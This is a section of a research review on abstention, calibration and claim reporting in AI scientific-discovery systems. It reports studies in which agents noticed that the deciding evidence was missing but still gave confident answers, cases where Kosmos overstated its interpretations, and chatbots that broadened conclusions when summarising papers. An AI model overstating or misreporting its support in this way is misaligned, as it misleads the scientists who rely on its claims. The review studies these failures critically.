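The system can withhold judgment either by returning the verdict "not enough information" or by abstaining, but its confidence score is poorly suited to that verdict. Suppose a claim has one condition about blood pressure and another about the participants' ages, and the evidence clearly shows that blood pressure fell but doesn't give the ages. The verdict is correctly "not enough information", but the confidence score comes from the blood pressure condition, even though the age condition is the one in doubt. If the evidence doesn't cover either condition, the score is close to zero, as it is when two sentences contradict each other. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that the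 score doesn't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence, although a researcher would respond to them differently.

The tests of the method used two datasets. SciFact contains scientific claims to support or refute, and PubMedQA contains yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical abstracts. For PubMedQA, the answer was "yes" if at least one critical condition was supported and none was contradicted. Six models were used in turn to split the claims: Flan-T5-large, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. All are older than today's leading models.

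On SciFact, the error rate was about 60 per cent when the system gave a verdict on every claim and about 51 per cent when it gave a verdict on only 80 per cent of them. Nearly all the verdicts it withheld must therefore have been wrong, which is what abstention should achieve. On PubMedQA, abstaining raised the error rate for all six models.

| Error rate on PubMedQA | All questions | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
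|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

On PubMedQA, with GPT-4o mini at 80 per cent coverage, about two thirds of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 44 per cent of those it gave. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that abstention sharply reduces risk on both datasets, often by half. Any such reduction on PubMedQA must come at coverage below 80 per cent.

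The SciFact result is also less general than it seems, because every claim in the test apparently had the label "not enough information". When the researchers disabled the evidence check, the system gave a noncommittal verdict by default and scored 100 per cent. Its macro-F1 score, an average over the three labels, was only 0.333, which fits a test where two of the labels never occurred. When the researchers forced the system to support or refute claims, it scored zero. If every claim did have the same label, the unmodified method wrongly supported or refuted about 60 per cent of them.

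Splitting the question into conditions seems to have hurt performance on PubMedQA. When Abdaljalil and colleagues left out that step, accuracy rose from 35 to 55 per cent with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5 to 55 per cent with Mistral Large. They attribute the accompanying drop in risk to more cautious abstention, but this can't explain why accuracy rose over all questions. A more likely reason is that each extra condition gives the system another chance to find a false contradiction. With three critical conditions and ten sentences, the system makes 30 comparisons. If each has a 2 per cent chance of a false contradiction and the errors are independent, the system will wrongly answer "no" 45 per cent of the time. Testing 20 effects and reporting whichever is significant produces false positives in the same way.

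### When the deciding evidence is missing

In Abdaljalil and colleagues' method, a program decides when to abstain. Agents that analyse data usually have to decide this themselves. To test whether they do, Zhang and Li removed the deciding evidence from the data files. The Claude agents flagged the gap in only 35 per cent of runs, and in 84 per cent of those they still gave the original answer. Across all these runs, the agents received 77 per cent of full credit on the benchmark.

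Zhang and Li removed every sample with deep decay from the data for a question about which gene becomes more active in deep tooth decay. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Biomni with Sonnet 5 all reported that no such sample was left. All three then answered VCAM1, based on the gene's known function, and received full marks. The scoring rule has no penalty for a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining, however low the confidence.

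Zhang and Li then repeated the experiment with an extra option, "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The three Claude models made 162 runs on each version of the data.

| | Intact data | Evidence removed | Evidence reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "insufficient" | 0% | 57% | 6% |
| Credit for the original answer, without the option | 95% | 77% | 30% |
| Credit for the original answer, with the option | 97% | 31% | 21% |

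The option more than halved the credit for answers without evidence and did not lower accuracy on intact data. For example, Sonnet 5 abstained instead of extrapolating on the question about the deleted gene TMPRSS2. The option did little for reversed data, as one would expect, because those files do support an answer. An agent that ignores them needs to change its conclusion rather than abstain.

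Even without the option, the agents had a separate field for reporting that the data could not determine the answer, but they could fill it in and still name a gene. The new option made them choose between the two. A discovery system's report form could likewise make "insufficient evidence" one of the possible conclusions instead of a separate remark. However, the option also hints that the data might be insufficient, and part of the improvement may come from that hint.

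In the synthetic genetics problems, the Claude agents reported missing data more reliably than shuffled data. They reported insufficient data in 78 per cent of runs when Zhang and Li left out the measurements from one of two groups. When the researchers shuffled genetic data or measured traits between individuals, the agents never reported insufficient data and estimated no effect. This is arguably the right reading of the shuffled files, because they look just like data from a study with no effect, and only someone who knows about the shuffling can tell that the result is uninformative.

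Leban and colleagues told their agents in advance how to abstain, and scored abstention as correct whenever the data could not determine an effect, but models that solved nearly all the answerable problems abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. On an exam modelled on real datasets, twelve agents passed between 59 and 96 per cent of the tasks marked right or wrong. GPT-6 Astra did best, and differences in abstention accounted for most of the variation in scores. The researchers also ran three agents ten times each on 45 tasks. An agent sometimes abstained on a task in one run and answered it in another, so a single run is weak evidence of whether an agent will abstain when it should.

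### Abstaining too readily

A system that always abstains never makes a false claim and would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable questions. The noncommittal version of Abdaljalil and colleagues' system did this on SciFact. A fair test therefore also needs answerable questions, preferably ones that closely resemble the unanswerable ones.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 194 questions about findings in Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, both with the option "I abstain from answering". The first version offered the correct answer and three wrong ones, and the second replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. They call it "false abstention" when a model abstains in the first version and "false commitment" when it chooses an answer in the second. Eight models answered each version three times,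 without access to the papers. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores and covers only the version with a correct answer.

| Model | Abstains, correct answer offered | Abstains, correct answer removed | Change in points (95% interval) | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 (5.7 to 16.6) | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 (−1.7 to 6.9) | 59% |
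| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 (0.9 to 11.6) | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 (5.7 to 16.1) | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 (0.6 to 7.4) | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 (−0.1 to 5.4) | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 (0.3 to 4.0) | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 (0.3 to 3.3) | 52% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Fable 5.1, after correction for multiple tests. Among the other models, Terra's interval rules out a rise of 5 points, so any response was small. Sonnet 5's interval includes both 0 and 5, so we can't tell whether it responded.

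An abstention is therefore weak evidence about whether the right answer was on the list. If half of the questions lack a correct option, an abstention by Astra raises the chance that the answer is missing only from 50 to 54 per cent.

Calling Astra's 63 per cent "false abstention" is harsh, though, because the models had no evidence to consult, and a model that hasn't learned a finding has good reason to abstain even when the correct answer is on the list. When Astra did answer, it was right 92 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one, it would score about 22 points per 100 questions with a correct option, while Terra, which always answers, would score about −140. With no penalty for wrong answers, Terra would score 52 and Astra 34.

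Sonnet 5 is a clearer case of abstaining without much benefit. It abstained on nearly half of the questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 6 per cent, yet both were right on 59 per cent of the questions they answered. Sonnet 5's abstentions were no more likely than Gemini's to fall on questions that the model would have got wrong.

No Arctic scientist checked the questions behind any of these figures, so some options marked wrong may be right. The test is also limited to multiple-choice questions, but *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that carry out tasks. It pairs tasks that differ by a small edit to the instructions, the data or the tools, so that the agent should act in one and abstain in the other.

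A laboratory can run a simpler check on its own system by giving it questions with known answers, letting it abstain, and then requiring a best guess on each question it declined. If the laboratory counts a wrong answer as four times as bad as a correct one is good, the system is abstaining too readily when more than 80 per cent of those guesses are right.

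## Matching claims to their support and showing the uncertainty

A rule such as "answer only above 80 per cent confidence" protects readers only if about 80 per cent of the claims a system makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. Statisticians call this match between stated confidence and the share of true claims "calibration".

### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose a discovery system states 50 claims at 90 per cent confidence, and later experiments show that 35 are true. That is 70 per cent, so the system was overconfident by 20 percentage points. If the claims are independent, bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a calibrated system would get about 45 right, with a standard deviation of about 2. But claims from one run often share a dataset or a piece of code, so a single mistake can make many of them false. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes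 a similar problem when an agent states its confidence at every step, because all the steps of a run share one outcome.

For a system that uses many levels of confidence, researchers usually sort its claims by confidence into about ten bins and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of claims. This gives the expected calibration error, which can be misleading on its own. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes two hypothetical agents that review code. Agent A gives every submission 70 per cent confidence, while Agent B gives correct submissions 95 per cent and incorrect ones 30 per cent. If 70 per cent of submissions are correct, A has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help anyone decide which submissions to trust. B has an error of 12.5 points, even though its scores perfectly separate correct submissions from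 incorrect ones.

The Brier score takes account of both qualities. Write cᵢ for the confidence in claim i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For n claims,

Brier score = [(c₁ − y₁)² + (c₂ − y₂)² + … + (cₙ − yₙ)²] / n

Lower scores are better. Agent A scores 0.21 and Agent B 0.03. The discovery system with 50 claims scores (35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9²)/50, or 0.25. If it had stated 70 per cent each time, it would have scored 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of its 20-point overconfidence. To get below 0.21, it would have to give its true claims more confidence than its false ones.

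The score also rewards honesty. If a claim has probability q of being true, the expected penalty for stating confidence c is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is smallest when c equals q. Exaggeration and excessive hedging therefore both worsen the expected score.

However, Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25 per cent confidence. This is lower, and so better, than the 0.21 expected from a system that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent, because it is easy to be fairly sure that a random guess is wrong.

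### Why calibration on a benchmark may not carry over

Most research on calibration concerns confidence in answers that are already known. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asks models for the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis before they see its result. This is closer to what a discovery system needs, because a model can't recall a finding that nobody has made yet the way it can recall a benchmark answer from training.

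Calibration also depends on the proportion of candidate claims that are true. Suppose half the claims in a benchmark are true, and a system states 90 per cent confidence whenever the evidence is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, this confidence is calibrated. A laboratory then uses the system to screen new drug targets, of which only one in ten is real. The prior odds are now 1 to 9, so the same evidence gives even odds, and only half of the claims stated at 90 per cent will be true. Correcting for this requires the proportion of real targets, which the system can only estimate on a new problem.

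Checking a model's calibration on actual discoveries is slow. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that a model can answer in seconds, while the measurements needed to support the answer may take weeks. Developers may well replace a model before anyone has tested enough of its claims.

### The Kosmos audit

An audit of finished reports can provide some of the missing evidence. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. For *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three of the system's reports. Expert scientists marked each one as supported or refuted without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for it. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

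| Type of statement | Supported | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretations say what the results mean, which is often what a reader most wants from a report, but they were the least reliable. With only 19 of them, the 95 per cent interval around their 57.9 per cent accuracy runs from about 36 to 77 per cent. The 57.9 per cent is also generous, because the evaluators had to assume that the findings behind an interpretation were correct and judge only the inference. If an interpretation rests on one data analysis and the two kinds of error are independent, the analysis and the inference will both be right only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579).

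Mitchener and colleagues attribute the weak interpretations to the system's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. They also report that independent evaluators found it prone to "excessively strong claims". The audit measures accuracy but not calibration, since it doesn't compare the verdicts with any stated probabilities. Its treatment of unclear statements may also inflate the measured accuracy. When an evaluator answered "unsure" because a statement was malformed or incomplete, the team provided clarification or information that readers of the original report would not have had, then asked for a definite verdict.

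Every statement in a Kosmos report links to the notebook or paper behind it, which makes some errors easier to find. In one statement, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between a group of lipids and the molecule carnosine. An evaluator found only a weak, non-significant correlation and concluded that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. A reader could look for such a mistake in the linked notebook. An overstated interpretation is harder to catch this way, because every analysis behind it may be correct. As *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* notes, an explanation can combine many true statements and still end in a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

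### How StatefulDiscovery forms and weakens claims

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*, try to prevent overstatement while the agent is still working. They start from the premise that claims that interpret the data more may be more valuable but need more support. In a dataset on reading, the claim that dyslexic readers are slower needs little beyond the measured speeds. Explaining how much extra time they need to start reading also requires a fitted model. The claim that a non-native language background makes the difficulty worse would go beyond the evidence unless the tasks were comparable across the groups.

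The StatefulDiscovery system keeps a written record outside the model's conversation. It groups the patterns that the agent notices into investigations, each with a main hypothesis, alternatives, and checks for artefacts and robustness. The record also contains the planned analyses, their results, what remains unresolved, and which other patterns deserve attention. After each round of analysis, the agent marks every hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive. It then decides whether to continue the investigation, drop it, switch to another or stop altogether.

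In one example, the agent noticed that accuracy fell more with faster reading among dyslexic readers than among others. The effect was statistically significant, and differences between the pages they read didn't explain it. But resampling the data gave an inconclusive result. The agent therefore recorded the hypothesis as partly supported, kept the claim cautious and left open the wider question of how dyslexic people read. An agent with no such record could easily have carried forward only the significant result.

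Chen and colleagues tested the system on 40 datasets from existing benchmarks, with the original questions removed. Each agent could run code 40 times and had to report whatever it found. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each claim from 1 to 5 for support and for discovery value, meaning how much the claim adds to a simple first analysis. Claims that scored at least 4 on both counted as high-quality. All five systems used the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus.

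| System | Support | Discovery value | Claims | High-quality claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coding agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 381 | 47 (12.3%) |
| AutoDiscovery | 3.70 | 2.59 | 387 | 36 (9.3%) |
| OpenEvolve | 4.78 | 1.44 | 351 | 16 (4.6%) |
| SAGA | 3.80 | 2.66 | 250 | 52 (20.8%) |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 261 | 64 (24.5%) |

Support alone is a poor target. OpenEvolve's claims were the best supported, but about a fifth merely described which data were available or how the files were formatted. StatefulDiscovery made more valuable claims, but on average they were less well supported than the plain agent's. Its lead over SAGA in the share of high-quality claims could easily be due to chance, and SAGA did better on the 21 biology datasets. Comparing whole sets of claims favoured StatefulDiscovery more clearly. Gemini chose StatefulDiscovery's set over SAGA's on 31 of 40 datasets,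 and GPT-5.5 did so on 27.

The researchers also built the system up one part at a time. Adding structured hypotheses increased discovery value but reduced average support to 3.18. Making the agent judge its evidence before stating a claim brought support back up to 3.63 but reduced the number of claims from 277 to 142. High-quality claims fell from 62 to 38 and the rest from 215 to 104, so the judging step removed good claims almost as readily as weak ones. Some of the change may be random, because each version was a separate run. Adding the step that chooses between investigations brought the number of high-quality claims back up to 64.

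The best evidence that the written record helps comes from a version of the agent that performed the same steps but kept its notes only in the conversation. Its support score was 3.11, compared with 3.76 with the record, and it produced 24 high-quality claims rather than 64. Discovery value didn't fall, so the record seems to have helped the agent more with restraining its claims than with finding interesting ones.

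These results depend on an AI judge, which Chen and colleagues compared with two human annotators on 120 claims for each score. For support, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the annotators' average, while the two annotators had a correlation of 0.81 with each other. The judge saw only the evidence attached to each claim, so it could not detect whether the agent had left out unfavourable analyses. Chen and colleagues call the claims "evidence-calibrated" but don't test whether claims stated with 80 per cent confidence are true 80 per cent of the time.

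### What a report has to show

A record kept during the work helps readers only if the important parts reach the report. King proposes that every scientific claim carry a machine-readable record containing:

- the hypothesis or model, and the evidence used to assess it;
- any deductions and simulations;
- the experiments chosen, with the reasons for choosing them;
- the observations and analyses;
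- how the system's beliefs changed as a result;
- which contributions came from people and which from machines;
- the uncertainty that remains.

For simulations, he distinguishes four sources of uncertainty: the model's structure, its parameters, its starting and boundary conditions, and errors in measurement or numerical approximation. In the tank example, a report that gave only the detector's 5 per cent error would cover just the last of these. It would leave out uncertainty about whether absorption is the right explanation, how strongly the water absorbs light, and whether the walls reflect some of the light.

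King's list doesn't explicitly include rival explanations or the result that would change the conclusion. Readers need both to judge how well a claim is supported. They also need to know where the claim applies, whether the system tested a prediction or a mechanism, which analyses it tried and which results went against it. *Symposium* (2026), a proposed shared record for communities of research agents, adds the purpose of the argument and what is at stake. This helps readers decide how much evidence to require, since evidence that justifies another experiment may not justify treating a patient. *Symposium* also requires agents to declare which of their published material counts as evidence, and other agents can cite only that material as evidence. This prevents an agent from reporting a speculative remark in another agent's discussion as a finding.

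None of this tests whether such records improve science. But a fuller report should take an automated system little extra work, because most of the contents are already in its logs.

### An overstated finding, rewritten

The Kosmos evaluators rejected, for example, one interpretation of data from mouse brains. Researchers had activated certain neurons in mice, which lowers body temperature and protects the brain from injury. They let one group cool and kept another warm, and a control group had no activation. Kosmos compared phosphatidylcholines, a common type of membrane lipid, across the groups. Polyunsaturated lipids made up 31.0 per cent of these in the cooled mice, 30.0 per cent in the warmed mice and 30.6 per cent in the controls. Kosmos described this as a "modest yet coherent shift" and concluded that the brain was adapting to cold by changing the composition of its lipids instead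 of replacing them wholesale, which could help preserve its membranes.

Kosmos described the difference between cooled and warmed mice as significant, but that depends on the test and on what the margins printed after the averages represent. If they are standard deviations, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and Welch's version, which allows the groups to vary by different amounts, gives about 0.07. If they are standard errors, the difference is far from significant. The table treats them as standard deviations and uses Welch's method for the interval.

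| What the reader needs | Rewritten finding |
|---|---|
| Exact scope | In the brains of 6 cooled and 5 warmed mice, the polyunsaturated share was 1.0 percentage point higher in the cooled group (95% interval −0.1 to 2.1). |
| Prediction or mechanism | The analysis tested neither. It compared group averages and did not measure membrane function or how fast lipids were replaced. |
| Rival explanations | The difference could be chance, or warming may have lowered the share. Other lipid changes may also cancel any effect on the membrane. |
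| Analyses tried | From the log: the number of lipid groups and comparisons examined before this one. |
| Contrary results | The controls fell between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either. |
| What would change the conclusion | A larger experiment could show whether cooled mice differ from controls. Measurements of membrane fluidity and lipid replacement would test the mechanism. |

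More than half of the difference comes from the warmed mice being below the controls, which an adaptation to cold wouldn't explain. The cooled mice were only 0.4 points above the controls. With this much variation between animals, an experiment would need about 30 mice per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The published example doesn't include the number needed for the fourth row, and without it a p-value near 0.05 is hard to interpret.

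Another problem with the claim about wholesale replacement is that replacement is a rate, and the dataset contains only one measurement for each mouse. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this limit for another conclusion from the same experiment, about how brain cells make nucleotides, because steady-state levels don't show how active a pathway is.

An average Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives with about 25 claims each, so few people will read a six-row table for every claim. The sentence that readers are most likely to copy therefore has to include the main qualification: "The polyunsaturated share was about one percentage point higher in 6 cooled mice than in 5 warmed mice, but neither group clearly differed from controls, and we did not test the effect on membranes."

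### Whether models can judge their own confidence

The rewritten finding gives no probability that the interpretation is true. A system could supply one, but the number may be unreliable. According to the research reviewed in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, alignment training tends to leave models overconfident. Models also give too much weight to early information and depart from Bayes' rule when evidence arrives in sequence. A laboratory can check for this order effect by giving a model the same independent results in several orders and seeing whether its final confidence changes.

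Self-reports can still be informative. Zhang and Li's agents claimed full support far less often when they ignored reversed data than when they followed the data, so their ratings gave some warning of a problem that their answers didn't reveal. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also describes early evidence that models can assess the validity of their own claims. Ratings may therefore help people decide which claims to check first, even if a rating of "90 per cent" doesn't mean that a claim has a 90 per cent chance of being correct.

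Judging new hypotheses seems to be harder. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. Three AI systems (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research) rated hypotheses on the same scales, including the probability of being true. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any scale and clustered in the upper middle of the range. Newer systems may do better. The scientists aren't a perfect standard, because they rated hypotheses as more probable when these resembled their own.

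Training may make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Developers can use the Brier score or a similar rule as a reward, so that a model does best by stating its true probability. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* extends such methods to forecasts of experimental results. But if the training examples come mostly from published experiments, the model may learn to overestimate how often untested ideas succeed.

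A system could report its track record instead of the model's own estimate. Kosmos, for example, could print next to an interpretation that evaluators had supported 11 of 19 earlier ones. This figure is imprecise and isn't specific to lipids, but it doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment. King similarly wants every module of a system to provide measurable claims about its competence and limits.

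### Whether qualifications survive a summary

Even a carefully qualified report may lose its qualifications when someone asks a chatbot to summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

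- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general;
- changing the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment reduced pain" becomes "the treatment reduces pain";
- turning a description into a recommendation.

The odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves, but models differed widely. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. Summaries by the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't differ significantly from the originals, but this is limited evidence that they were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds ratio of about 2.3 fell just short of significance, while ChatGPT-4.5's ratio of about 2.4 just reached it.

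Across all models, asking them to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. ChatGPT-4o's count on the medical abstracts rose from 65 to 80. Setting the temperature, or randomness, to zero cut the odds by 76 per cent compared with 0.7, but people using an ordinary chat window usually can't change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 7.7), and the experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. People can therefore shorten a paper without broadening its claims, at least when they are experts writing for doctors.

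Peters and Chin-Yee measured wording and did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader versions. A statement in the present tense can be justified, and over half of the original abstracts already contained a broad conclusion by their definition. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones, so it isn't safe to assume that today's models do either better or worse.

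Abstracts may also be reporting negative results less often. Bao and colleagues searched 39 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the share of abstracts with no null finding had been falling for years but rose again after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, but comparing years can't rule out other changes in what researchers studied or published after the pandemic. It also can't show whether researchers found fewer null results or just left them out of the abstract.

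Much less is known about how readers respond to qualifications that are kept. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) found that retained records more often let readers recover and check the support for a claim. This shows that people can use the records when they set out to check, but not that ordinary readers open them or that seeing "neither group clearly differed from controls" changes what they believe. A laboratory could test the effect of the wording by giving some scientists the original Kosmos statement about lipids and others the rewritten one, then asking each how much of a limited budget they would spend on following it up. If both groups chose the same amount, the qualification would have been accurate but would not have affected their decisions.
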